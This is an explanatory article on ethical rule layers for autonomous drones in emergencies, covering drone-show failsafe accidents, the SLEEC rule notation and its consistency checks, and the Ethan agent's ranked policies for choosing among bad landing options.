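# Ethical rule sets for autonomous drones in emergencies: writing them, connecting them to flight control and validating them

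## What a rule layer is and why a drone might need one

A rule layer is software that applies written ethical rules to the actions a drone could take, either permitting or forbidding each action or selecting among them. Engineers have proposed it for civil drones in emergencies, when the aircraft may have seconds to act and no working link to a person. The rule layer works above the autopilot, which stabilises the drone and flies it along a commanded path. It also differs from the failsafes drones already carry, which are fixed responses to faults, such as returning home when the radio link drops.

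The public saw ordinary failsafes at work in an accident in Sydney on the evening of 25 May 2026. About 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay, part of Darling Harbour, for a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. Early in the show some left the formation and 89 came down, but nobody was hurt. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, counted 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk.

Each drone then responded according to instructions that its makers and operators had set before take-off. SkyMagic, the British company that flew the show, told SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*) that an unforeseen change in radio frequency had degraded the drones' positioning. The affected drones began a failsafe landing. Those that reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show area, shut down their motors and fell. According to a longer version of the company's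 statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the pilots also sent a stop command that held the fleet in place, then called the unaffected drones home. Within a few minutes, the fleet had used all four of the usual emergency responses: hover, land at once, return home and end the flight.

This is the operator's account of its own accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) is still investigating and expects to finish in the last quarter of the year, so the cause is unconfirmed.

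### A drone's control system, from the motors up

*UAVs Meet LLMs* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unmanned aerial vehicles and language models, divides a drone into functional modules. Most emergencies begin with a fault in one of them. The core of the autopilot is low-level control software, which on a drone with several rotors adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the aircraft level and on course. A common method compares the commanded attitude with the measured one and corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing.

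The autopilot relies on navigation software to estimate the aircraft's position, orientation and speed. The software combines satellite signals with readings from motion sensors, a barometer and sometimes cameras, giving more weight to the measurements it estimates to be more reliable. An ordinary satellite fix is too coarse for a drone show because it can be off by several metres, while the aircraft may fly about 1.5 metres apart. Operators therefore place a stationary receiver nearby and use its readings to reduce the error to centimetres. If SkyMagic is right, the trouble in Sydney began at this navigation level.

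The mission planner sits above navigation and turns a goal into a route. On a more capable drone, it searches a map for a path around obstacles and revises the path in flight using data from cameras, radar or laser sensors. On a show drone, planning ends before launch, and the aircraft carries a list of timed waypoints and colour changes. The operator is at the top, watching a ground station and sending commands by radio. A rule layer would normally sit between the planner and the autopilot, where it can compare the available actions before one becomes a flight path.

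### Failsafes as judgements made in advance

In an earlier accident in July 2023, 427 of 500 show drones went into Victoria Harbour in Melbourne after meeting winds above their published limit. ATSB's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes how the drone, a 725-gram quadcopter, responds to each kind of fault. The Sydney drones came from a different maker, and their failsafe logic may differ in detail.

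In the Newton's loiter mode, the aircraft holds its position and height until a pilot sends another command. Choosing this response assumes that the aircraft can stay where it is and that a person will use the time. Neither assumption held in Melbourne, where the wind in the show area was more than twice the limit and the drones could not hold their positions. The ground station began to lose contact with most of them 42 seconds after the pilot successfully commanded them to loiter.

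A drone instructed to land at once descends to whatever is directly below it. The mode works the same way over a closed harbour, where the operator would lose the drone, and over a street market, where spinning rotors would come down among people.

Returning to the launch point prioritizes recovering the aircraft and assumes a clear path. The Newton has no obstacle-avoidance sensors. The ATSB notes that commanding the whole swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions, and that this response suited only single aircraft or small groups.

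Ending the flight is the most drastic of the four. If a Newton crosses its geofence, it first tries to fly back inside. If it stays outside, the motors stop and it falls without control. The designers accepted the certain loss of the aircraft, and some danger to anything underneath it, to keep a stray drone from travelling further towards the public. This trade-off depends on an exclusion zone, a spectator-free area that the operator sizes using the drones' height and top speed. In Sydney, a festival spokesperson told SBS News that, to their knowledge, no drone had landed outside the zone. A worker quoted by Bored Panda heard drones smash onto the concrete marina from 10 or 20 metres away, which shows why the zone mattered.

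A failsafe also depends on numbers that someone enters before take-off, and it gives people outside a boundary little protection if the boundary is in the wrong place. At a holiday show in Orlando in 2024, a drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in September 2026, and FOX 35 Orlando summarised them in *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash that seriously injured 7-year-old* (2026). The show area was 59 feet out of place, towards the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence to match. The drone reached 66 miles per hour before it crossed the boundary, and its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour.

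All of these settings contain a value judgement. Someone has ranked the public above the aircraft, or recovering the aircraft above the trouble of checking the ground, without seeing the emergency in which the ranking will apply. This works fairly well for a light show, because the organisers can clear the ground beforehand and losing a drone is less serious than injuring someone.

### Why a person cannot always decide

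Leaving each judgement to an operator on the ground often fails, as Melbourne illustrates. The pilot in command first tried to halt the swarm 88 seconds after giving the launch command. That attempt did nothing because the pilot had not selected any aircraft to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone that still had a connection. The copilot then switched off the motors of a single runaway drone on the pilot's instruction. By that time more than 400 others were showing errors, too many for two people to assess one by one, whatever their training.

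The ground station then lost its radio connection to almost 400 drones in 20 seconds, a failure known as lost link. The pilots could no longer change what the aircraft were doing. Many were hovering as ordered, some were on their way back, and others, mostly those with critical faults, were landing where they were.

Height also limits how long an operator has to respond. The Melbourne operator had approval to fly up to 120 metres. A drone that loses all its thrust at that height reaches the ground in about five seconds, ignoring air resistance, or a few seconds more with it. That time runs out before an operator can notice an alarm, find the aircraft on a screen, look at the ground beneath it and get a command to the drone. A partial failure leaves more time, though often not much more.

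The Melbourne and Orlando accidents do not necessarily show a need for ethical software, and simpler remedies should come before a rule layer. In Melbourne, the ground station displayed the wind speed throughout but gave no alert, and the pilots did not know the display existed. The ATSB recommended an active warning, and the operator introduced test flights to measure the wind and fixed points at which to abandon a launch. In Orlando, the pilot carried on after losing control of 43 drones and later told investigators that stepping in might have created further hazards. A second run through the checklist might have caught the error before takeoff.

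The case for a rule layer is stronger where nobody can clear the ground below the drone. A delivery drone crosses streets and gardens that its operator does not control, and a drone in a disaster zone may have survivors beneath it at any moment. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of the Queensland University of Technology, writing about the Sydney failure in ScienceAlert, argue that on such aircraft the responsibility for handling an emergency moves from the pilot to the aircraft itself. Its software has to find possible landing places, taking account of people, vehicles and buildings, select the one with the lowest risk, and guide a possibly damaged machine to it. They add that the information may be incomplete and that there may be no perfect solution. They don't explain how to compare different kinds of harm, such as a small chance of hitting a pedestrian and near-certain damage to a roof,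 and software can make that comparison only if somebody writes down how.

### Safe by design, or comparing right and wrong in flight

The philosopher James Moor supplied the usual vocabulary for this difference in 2006, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*. An implicit ethical agent, in his terms, is a machine whose designers have built it to avoid bad outcomes, although nothing inside it represents good or bad. Cash machines and aircraft autopilots were among his examples. An explicit ethical agent holds some representation of ethical considerations and works out from them what to do in the situation at hand. ("Agent" here means only a thing that acts. Moor kept a separate category, the full ethical agent, for beings with consciousness, intentions and free will, such as an ordinary adult.)

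Ethics is implicit in the failsafes in Sydney and Melbourne and, in a modest sense, explicit in a rule layer. Suppose a delivery drone's battery is failing above a riverside path. A fixed failsafe would land it on the path, where three people are walking. A rule layer receives a list of what the drone can still do: land on the path, ditch in the river and lose the parcel, or try to fly home across a busy road with an even chance of getting there. If its rules put avoiding harm to people ahead of saving property, it selects the river. The same rules would select the path if people were swimming in the river and nobody was on the path.

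In both designs, people make the moral judgement before the flight. With a failsafe they fix the response, while with a rule layer they fix the standard for comparing responses and let the choice depend on sensor data. That dependence is the whole appeal of a rule layer and also its main weakness. The rule about harming people is useless if the drone cannot detect the swimmers, and a wrong detection can send it somewhere worse than the fixed response would have. A geofence cut-off has few parts and engineers can test it thoroughly, whereas a rule layer adds sensors, predictions and rules, each of which can be wrong. Its designers should therefore have to show that it is better than the simpler design, at least where an operator can keep people out from under the drone.

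### From the ethical governor to civil drones

The idea of a separate ethical component has a military origin. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described an "ethical governor" in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He named it after the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. The governor sat between the part of a weapon system that proposed an attack and the part that carried it out, and checked each proposal against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. An attack could go ahead only if it broke no prohibition and an obligation required it. The software then estimated the damage to civilians and their property, and blocked the attack if there was no acceptable way to carry it out. In one simulated case, the governor blocked a strike on a gathering of enemy fighters because they were in a cemetery.

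Civil designers kept the separate component and the written rules, but they could not rely on refusing to act. Arkin's governor could always hold fire as an acceptable fallback. A drone with a dying battery has no such option, because it will come down even if its software forbids every available landing. A civil rule layer must therefore be able to rank the options and choose one even when all of them are bad. Ethan, an experimental software agent for unmanned aircraft, picks the least serious breach of its rules, and NASA's "Moral Compass" arbitrates between safety functions that call for different manoeuvres.

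### How far civil drones decide for themselves

Most civil drones depend on human operators for flight control and have only limited autonomy, in simple scenarios (Tian and colleagues, 2025). *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) places traditional drones at autonomy levels 1 to 2: they follow waypoints, run scripted logic and need a person in the loop. The same survey describes an emerging class of "agentic" drones at levels 4 to 5, which would interpret their surroundings, change their plans in flight and work with minimal supervision. These levels classify designs and give little indication of how many such aircraft are in service.

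A low rating can mislead because it describes normal flight, with a person watching. Once the link is lost, a level 1 drone acts without supervision just as a level 5 drone does, but it has far fewer responses to choose from. The Sydney fleet was flying a scripted show supervised by a team of pilots, yet dozens of its drones landed or shut down without individual orders from a pilot.

The evidence from the two Australian accidents suggests that neither fleet had explicit ethical rules. The ATSB lists six flight modes and six error codes for the Newton, and the automatic responses it describes are fixed, with no step that weighs one harm against another. SkyMagic's public statements about the Sydney drones also describe fixed responses. Both fleets flew light shows over exclusion zones, where a rule layer would have had little use, so this evidence doesn't show whether any delivery, inspection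 or rescue drone now in service has one.

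## Writing rules a drone can check, and removing contradictions

Software cannot check a principle such as "do not harm people" until somebody has written down what counts as harm in a given situation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give an example in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the paper that introduced Ethan. Moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when an unmanned aircraft is on the ground, but be harmless when it is in the air, so the software also has to take the context into account. Their prototype treats each phase of flight as a separate context, and the programmer lists the observable outcomes that would break a principle in that phase. For an aircraft lining up on a runway, the list includes collisions with people and with a manned aircraft.

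### From a principle to a rule

The first step is to list the emergencies and what the drone can sense and do in each. For the delivery drone with the failing battery in the previous section, the list might include low energy, a dead motor, a lost link and another aircraft on a collision course. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a general procedure of this kind. It begins with capabilities because they raise ethical questions and limit the answers. Fitting a camera creates a privacy problem for bystanders, and a machine cannot fulfil a duty to summon help if it has no way to call anyone.

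The team then names the people each emergency affects. When the battery is failing, these are the walkers on the path, any swimmers in the river, drivers on the road, the customer and the operator. If the team forgets the swimmers at this step, it will probably forget them in every rule that follows.

Calinescu and colleagues next draw principles from law, standards, professional codes, ethical theory and local custom. Each principle needs a stand-in that a sensor can measure, which they call a proxy. In their main example, a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home, a spoken "yes" is the proxy for respecting the person's autonomy. For a drone, "nobody detected within ten metres of the landing point" could be the proxy for not harming people. This proxy is narrower than the principle, because the drone could harm someone its sensors miss under a tree canopy.

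The team can now write the rule, here with invented numbers. When the battery is critical and the drone can't reach home, it must begin landing within 15 seconds, at a site with nobody detected within ten metres. If no such site exists and the river is clear, it ditches in the river. Software can check the rule's trigger, required action, deadline and exception.

The last step is to record who approved the rule, in what role, which principle it serves and where its numbers came from. After an accident, somebody will ask why the distance was ten metres rather than twenty, and the people who chose it may have left the company.

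In practice, the team repeats these steps several times, because a rule may need a sensor that the drone doesn't have. The team can add the sensor, change the rule or drop the capability that caused the problem. If none of these works, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a proper result.

### The firefighting drone

The most developed notation for such rules is SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Beverley Townsend of York Law School and her colleagues published the method for eliciting the rules in 2022. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a formal language for them. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the language's wording, and preferred it to the programmer's "if, then, else" because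 it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

A rule in this language has the form "when *trigger* then *response* within *time* unless *exception*". The trigger is an event, such as the battery becoming critical, and may include a condition on a measure, which is a value the drone can read at any moment, such as air temperature. An exception can cancel the response or replace it with another. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback for a missed deadline. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules govern how a system responds to conditions it meets, while other software handles its overall goals.

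Getir Yaman and colleagues illustrate the language with a firefighting drone. The drone is a software model inspired by research on such aircraft, and they do not report flying one. It is meant to detect a warehouse fire with a thermal camera, report the location to a remote operator and spray water until the fire brigade arrives. Four of the published rules show most of what the language can do.

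| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | The camera starts and a person is nearby | Sound the alarm within 2 seconds | |
| Rule 3 | The alarm sounds | Do not go home for 5 minutes | |
| Rule 4 | The camera starts | Sound the alarm | A person is nearby: go home instead. Air above 35 °C: no response required |
| Rule A | The battery is critical and the air is below 25 °C | Go home within 1 minute | |

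Rule 2 protects privacy and sets a deadline for the drone's warning. Rule 1, an earlier version, had no deadline, so the drone could warn people after filming them, which is too late to protect their privacy. A longer version adds "otherwise go home" in case the loudspeaker has failed and the drone cannot give the warning.

Rule 3 exists because the operators may be standing at the home point, and the drone should not approach them while its alarm is sounding. The language requires a time limit on every prohibition, because a prohibition without one would permanently disable the return home. It also doesn't allow phrases such as "in a few minutes", so the specialists who used it had to give numbers.

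The last exception in Rule 4 takes priority. At 40 °C the rule requires nothing, even with a person nearby, because Getir Yaman and colleagues take the heat as a sign of fire, which outweighs a bystander's privacy. At 20 °C the drone goes home if somebody is nearby and sounds the alarm if nobody is. Temperature is a weak proxy for fire, since a summer afternoon in Sydney can pass 35 °C with nothing burning. Rule 4 also conflicts with Rule 2. When a person is nearby in mild temperatures, Rule 2 requires an alarm, while Rule 4 sends the drone home on the grounds that an alarm close to a person is antisocial, so a real team would have to choose between them.

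Rule A is the only one of the four about an emergency on board. It sends the drone home to recharge when there is no sign of fire. The temperature condition is there so that a drone near a fire keeps working even if that exhausts its battery, which gives fighting the fire priority over saving the aircraft. "Go home" is an instantaneous event in this language, so a drone satisfies the rule by starting its return. The rule does not require a check of whether the drone has enough energy to arrive or what lies beneath its route.

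### Finding rules that clash, repeat or leave gaps

A drone cannot always obey both Rule 3 and Rule A, even though they appear compatible. Suppose the battery becomes critical at 20 °C, so Rule A gives the drone one minute to go home. Thirteen seconds later the alarm sounds, and Rule 3 forbids going home for five minutes. After another 47 seconds, Rule A requires the return while Rule 3 still forbids it.

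Getir Yaman and colleagues' software found this sequence automatically. It turns each rule into a small process that defines which events can happen as a clock ticks, and runs two of these processes together so that an event they share can happen only if both allow it. A model checker, a program that explores the states the pair can reach, then checks for a state in which no useful event is possible. Rules without deadlines can fail in a similar way. In another pair, one rule permits only going home and the other only the alarm, so time keeps passing but the drone may do neither.

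The redundancy check compares the behaviour that two rules allow. A drone that sounds the alarm within two seconds has also sounded the alarm, so Rule 1 allows everything that Rule 2 allows. Rule 1 therefore adds nothing, and the team can delete it.

Comparing rules in pairs cannot show that the whole set has left something out. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) look for such gaps using a solver, a program that searches for any situation satisfying a list of logical conditions. The rule writers describe a bad outcome, called a concern, and the solver looks for a sequence of events that obeys every rule and still produces it. For Rules 1 to 4 and Rule A, one concern could be that the battery becomes critical and the drone does not return. At 30 °C, Rule A does not apply and no other rule mentions the battery,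 so the rules allow this outcome.

The same technique finds redundancy in a larger set. To test a rule *R*, the solver receives the other rules together with the negation of *R*:

(*Rules* without *R*) and not *R*

If no sequence of events satisfies this, the other rules already guarantee *R*. To find conflicts, the solver tests whether a rule can ever apply without forcing a breach of another. Several papers, including *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), distinguish a "vacuous conflict", where a rule clashes every time it applies, from a "situational" one, which occurs only in particular circumstances, as with Rules 3 and A.

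A rule set can also be so strict that it defeats the machine's purpose. The home-help robot described by Calinescu and colleagues had a rule to call emergency support when it found a person on the floor, unless the person did not agree to the call. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would never have called for help in that case. The revised rule applied the exception only to a responsive person, so the robot also needed a way to ask "Are you okay?" and detect an answer. A rescue drone that waits for a survivor's consent would need the same change.

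These mistakes were common in two rule sets written for case studies. For the firefighting drone, five specialists in ethics, law, psychology and engineering wrote 13 rules, and Getir Yaman and colleagues added four. The tool reported eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs among the 17, and the specialists agreed that all were real. They then deleted, merged and reworded rules, leaving nine. The count was high partly because several people were writing about the same few functions and sometimes gave one function different names. The second set, for a robot that helps people dress, had 21 rules with three conflicts and six redundancies, and ended with 16.

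Feng and colleagues examined 233 rules from nine projects, after the rule writers had already reviewed them by hand. They report 62 faults in the abstract, but the genuine faults in their case-by-case results add up to 68: 38 unmet concerns, 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of excessive strictness. Unmet concerns were almost twice as common as conflicts, and the most common repair was to add a rule. One project, a drone system for detecting tree disease, had only 15 rules but three conflicts, one redundancy and five unmet concerns. The rule writers worked separately from the colleagues who built the tool, but they also co-wrote the paper, so an independent team might find the tool harder to use.

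The solver took less than a minute per project on a laptop. The pairwise method took up to 38 minutes for a set of rules with their original deadlines. Both are fast enough for a design office. With deadlines eight times longer, though, the pairwise method's redundancy check on the largest set did not finish in six hours. Finding no problems with the solver is still incomplete evidence, because the method does not cover every kind of situational conflict and tests only the concerns that somebody thought to write down.

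Later work has concentrated on helping people repair the faults the solver finds. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor that marks the clauses responsible for a fault in readable form, although the evidence that it is useful comes from a preliminary study with eight people. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) sets an order for repairs. Conflicts come first, because the solver ignores conflicting situations when it searches for gaps, and redundancies come last because they are the least serious. Calinescu and colleagues also describe a tool, guided by a language model, that helps people understand and resolve faults after a formal check has found them. Each repair the model proposes should go back through the solver, because it may read well but create a new conflict.

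A fix that people have agreed on can still leave a gap in the rules. The specialists changed Rule 3 so that the alarm blocks the return only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds. This removes the clash described above, in which the battery was already critical. But if a charged battery becomes critical two minutes after the alarm, the ban still has three minutes to run. Another of the specialists' rules tells a drone with a critical battery to go home but sets no deadline. On paper, the drone can obey both rules by waiting, because neither accounts for the battery running out.

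GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, a small demonstration published with a 2026 conference paper, encodes the rules as software that receives sensor values and returns a required action. Only Rules 4 and A are active in the published code, and comments mark the others as redundant or conflicting. In the one decision shown, the camera has started, a person is nearby, the air is at 10 °C and the wind is strong. After about 40 milliseconds, which is quick enough for most emergencies, the software requires the drone to go home. However, none of the five rules uses the wind reading. Because wind brought down most of a fleet in Melbourne, a reviewer should ask about any value that the drone measures but no rule uses.

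### Bringing in the Rules of the Air

Some of a drone's rules are already law. The Rules of the Air, written for pilots, cover who gives way, how high to fly and what to do when communication fails. Dubot's 2012 study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, groups their requirements under safety, priority, communication, predictability and emergency procedures. Over a congested area, for example, an aircraft must fly high enough to land in an emergency without hurting people on the ground. When two aircraft converge, the less manoeuvrable one usually has right of way, but an aircraft in distress has priority over both.

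Making these rules checkable means specifying what they leave to a pilot's judgement. A drone that gives way to aircraft in distress must be able to recognise distress, and one that flies "high enough" needs an estimate of how far it can glide or steer after a fault. A rotor drone without power can barely glide. Dubot cites an estimate that only 30% of the rules for manned aircraft applied unchanged to unmanned ones, 54% might apply or need revision, and 16% did not apply. The estimate predates much of today's drone regulation, but the first job is still to sort the rules, copying those that fit, translating those that partly fit, and asking the regulator about the rest.

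According to Dubot, the Rules of the Air also allow a pilot to depart from them in the interest of safety, and Dennis and colleagues point out that people expect a pilot to break them when that would preserve life. The Ethan prototype ranks two of these rules, one on turning right to avoid a head-on collision and one on a 500-foot limit, below avoiding a collision. (The next section explains these rankings.) Ethan first tries the plans it already has, which its designers assume to be lawful. It requests other plans only if none is available or the one it tried isn't working.

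That order suggests three conditions for an exception. The danger should be to somebody's life, not to a parcel or a schedule. The lawful response should have failed or be impossible, as when a drone that ought to turn right has a wall on that side. Breaking the rule should also not simply move the danger to other people. This last condition matters most for the height rules, which protect people below. A drone that drops to rooftop height to avoid a helicopter may save the crew but hit a pedestrian.

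An exception that meets these conditions should end when the danger that caused it has passed, and the drone should report the deviation to air traffic services, as a pilot would. The team should ask the regulator whether software may use a discretion that the law gives to pilots, and get the answer in writing before coding the exception.

### Who has the authority to write them

Calinescu and colleagues propose involving ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users, with further advice from specialists, community groups and the public. They call for better ways to settle disagreements but do not say whose view should prevail. The drone examples drew on a much narrower range of people. None of the five specialists who wrote firefighting rules had firefighting listed as their field. Dennis and colleagues took their scenarios from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force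 navigator and a private pilot. Each group had knowledge the other lacked, but neither represented the people on the ground.

People can help write a civil drone's rules without having authority over them, and that authority has to be divided. The regulator sets limits that nobody else can relax, including the right-of-way and height rules and any exceptions to them. Within those limits, the operator decides matters that mainly concern its own aircraft and cargo, such as how readily to sacrifice the drone. The operator's commercial interest is a reason not to let it decide alone how much risk strangers face.

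An emergency service should have final authority over local priorities inside a disaster zone, because it knows where its crews are working and which roads the ambulances need. Its rules should expire when the operation ends, or a drone may keep treating an ordinary street as a cleared one.

The local community has the weakest formal position, although the drones fly over its members. Residents know that a field listed as empty fills up on market day, or that filming a funeral would cause offence. If every neighbourhood had a veto, a drone crossing five of them would have to follow five sets of rules, which might conflict. It would be more workable for residents to submit facts and objections before approval and for the regulator to answer them in public. The regulator would still have to judge how much risk other people should bear.

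The rule set should also cover orders given during a flight. Dubot's draft set for autonomous aircraft requires the aircraft to obey authorised people, such as the operator and air traffic services, unless an order conflicts with the rule against injuring people. It does not cover disagreements between authorised people, so the approved set should specify whose order takes priority in each context.

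### Cases that nobody foresaw

One objection to this method is that no finite list of rules can cover every case. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing, who made this point about human conduct in 1950, and they accept that nobody knows how to tell when a rule set is sufficient. Adding exceptions does not solve the problem, because each exception covers only a case that somebody foresaw.

The usual solution is to add a default rule for situations that match nothing else, and a condition for handing the decision to a person. In the GSSI Robotics code the default is "do nothing", so the rule layer imposes no obligation and the drone carries on as before. This is reasonable when the question is about cameras, but a poor choice when a motor is failing. For an emergency, the default might be to hold position and ask the operator, then begin a fixed failsafe landing if no answer arrives within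 ten seconds or the battery falls below a set level.

Such a default has the same weaknesses as the hover command that failed in Melbourne. Even with a working link, the operator may be no better than the software at interpreting a strange situation, particularly through one camera.

A more serious limit is that the default applies only if the software detects that no rule fits, and an unforeseen case often looks like a familiar one. On a hot day with no fire, for example, Rule 4 still matches and switches off the privacy protection, so the software never applies the default.

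Ethan deals with part of this problem by keeping its principles broader than its plans. If no existing plan works, it requests new ones from a planner, which labels each with the principles it might break. Programmers therefore do not need to foresee every manoeuvre, but the planner must still identify the harm. The published experiments did not test whether a planner can do this, because the planners were hard-coded for each scenario.

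Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for systems that learn or work in open environments. She adds checks during operation. For each check, the designer specifies a property that should hold over some interval and a repair to attempt if it doesn't. Such a check can catch a symptom even if nobody foresaw the cause. For example, a requirement that a hovering drone stay within a few metres of its assigned point would have exposed the trouble in Melbourne without any rule about wind. However, the designer would still have had to choose that property in advance, and the drone would have needed somewhere safe to go.

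## Ranking the rules for cases in which every option breaks one

Even a rule set without contradictions can leave a drone with no option that obeys every rule. A failing aircraft, for example, may have three places to come down, each of which would break a different rule. Its software can choose among them only if someone has already decided which breach is worst. Ethan, the experimental agent from the previous sections, makes this choice with a ranked policy, a list of rules ordered by how serious it is to break each one. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster introduced ranked policies in 2013 and returned to them in a journal article in 2016.

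### How Ethan picks a plan

Ethan is a language for writing agents, which are programs that hold beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. A programmer writes the ordinary plans in advance and gives each one a triggering event and a set of conditions. In normal flight, the agent runs these plans without comparing them ethically.

The agent records every plan it tries and does not repeat one for the same goal. When it has no untried plans left, it sends the planner the goal and the list of rules that matter in the current phase of flight. It never sends the rules' ranks, because Dennis and colleagues preferred to keep the policy private. The planner returns labelled plans, and the agent compares them, flies the best one and tries the next best if that fails.

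The policy gives each outcome that would break a rule in that phase a whole number, its rank. A higher number means a more serious breach. To compare two plans, Ethan in effect counts the rules of each rank that they might break, starting with the highest rank. If *n*ₖ(*P*) is the number of rank-*k* rules that plan *P* might break, then *P* is better than *Q* when

*n*ₖ(*P*) < *n*ₖ(*Q*) at the highest rank *k* where the two counts differ.

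Lower ranks matter only when the plans tie at every more serious rank. If the counts match at every rank, the plans are equally ethical and the definition allows either. One of the two conditions in the definition printed in 2013 can never hold, because a misprint makes it compare a plan's breaches with themselves, but the other orders the plans correctly in all three scenarios below.

Whether Ethan does the right thing depends on whether its plans are labelled correctly. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a proof that the agent executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The proof holds even when those beliefs are wrong, for example because the planner overlooked a swimmer.

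### Three emergencies

In the brake scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right side. The policy ranks damaging the unmanned aircraft as 1, hitting airport hardware as 2, hitting people as 3 and hitting a manned aircraft as 4. Turning left risks violations ranked 1 and 2, turning right risks 1 and 3, and going straight risks 4. Ethan turns left, as most pilots presumably would.

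The labels for the right turn leave out the lights on that side. The omission doesn't affect the ranking here, because the person on the right already makes that plan worse than the left turn, but it shows how easily a planner can miss a harm, even in a handwritten scenario. Hitting a manned aircraft ranks as worse than hitting someone on foot, probably because of an unstated assumption that an aircraft may carry several people, and the rank stays the same if this one carries only a pilot.

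The intruder scenario begins in cruise, with another aircraft approaching head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so Ethan turns right and waits for a set time to see whether the danger has passed, but the intruder is still on a collision course. Ethan has used its only lawful plan, so it requests alternatives. The policy assigns rank 2 to breaking either the right-turn rule or the 500-foot rule, rank 3 to hitting something on the ground and rank 4 to hitting an aircraft.

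The planner offers a left turn (which breaks a rank 2 rule), a return to base (rank 4) and an emergency landing (ranks 4, 3 and 2). Ethan first turns left, but the intruder matches the turn. Ethan then returns to base, which works. It chooses this over the emergency landing because both break a rank 4 rule, but the landing also breaks rules of ranks 3 and 2.

The ranking does not account for the time that failed manoeuvres take. If the two aircraft are closing at 60 metres per second, two five-second attempts bring them 600 metres closer together. The agent would need new labels after each attempt, because a landing that was possible at the first alarm may no longer be possible by the third attempt.

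In the low-fuel scenario, Ethan cannot find a safe landing site and the planner returns three bad ones.

| Landing site | Rules the landing might break, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) |

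The field with people is the worst option because it is the only site with a breach at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, so Ethan compares them at rank 3. The power-line field has a breach at that rank and the road does not, so Ethan lands on the road.

These rankings do not quite follow from the general policy in the same paper, which lists four principles. Their breaches, from least to most serious, are damage to property, damage to the drone itself, harm to animals and harm to people. The policy therefore puts the drone above other people's property, while the brake and low-fuel scenarios rank damage to the drone lowest. The scenarios have the better order, because operators have an obvious reason to put their own aircraft first if the rules let them. But anyone deriving new rules from the general policy would get the policy's order instead.

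### A list in the wrong order

The 2013 paper also contains a more dangerous error in its code listing for the brake scenario, which reverses the ranking given in the text. The listing gives damage to the unmanned aircraft rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and manned aircraft 1. Higher numbers are more serious in the paper, so turning left would break rules of ranks 4 and 3, turning right would break rules of ranks 4 and 2, and going straight would break only the rule of rank 1. An aircraft programmed from this listing would therefore go straight and hit the manned aircraft.

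The listing for the intruder scenario numbers its ranks as the text does, so no single convention makes both listings right. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, which suggests that the mistake is in the printed code and not in their prototype's behaviour. The mistake is easy to miss because all four rules are present, with correct names and four different ranks.

Proving that the software obeys its policy would not reveal a reversed ranking, because the software would obey the reversed policy too. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, separate such proofs from tests on specific scenarios, which check whether the rules themselves are right. One test with an obvious answer, such as a choice between hitting runway lights and hitting a manned aircraft, would expose the reversal. A team could also store the policy as an ordered list of names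 and let the software generate the numbers, so that nobody has to remember which end of the scale is worse.

### What a strict ranking ignores

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers whether a plan would break a rule but not how badly. This is its main simplification, and it leaves out three kinds of information that a pilot would want.

The labels leave out probability. A plan that risks a breach gets the same label whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. A large field with a single walker at the far end gets the same rank 5 label as one with a football match in progress.

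Ranking the rules also doesn't account for the degree of harm. Cracking one runway light and destroying the airport's radar would both count as hitting airport hardware, and bruising a person and killing one would both count as hitting a person.

The ranking also doesn't account for the number of people. It counts the rules a plan might break, and one rule covers everyone in the field, so forty people count the same as one unless somebody writes a separate rule for crowds.

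Counting broken rules also makes the result depend on how finely the rules are divided. In the low-fuel case, the policy ranks the road above the power-line field because the field has an extra label for hitting objects on the ground. If the object is a power line, the policy may be counting one accident twice, once as damage to infrastructure and once as a collision.

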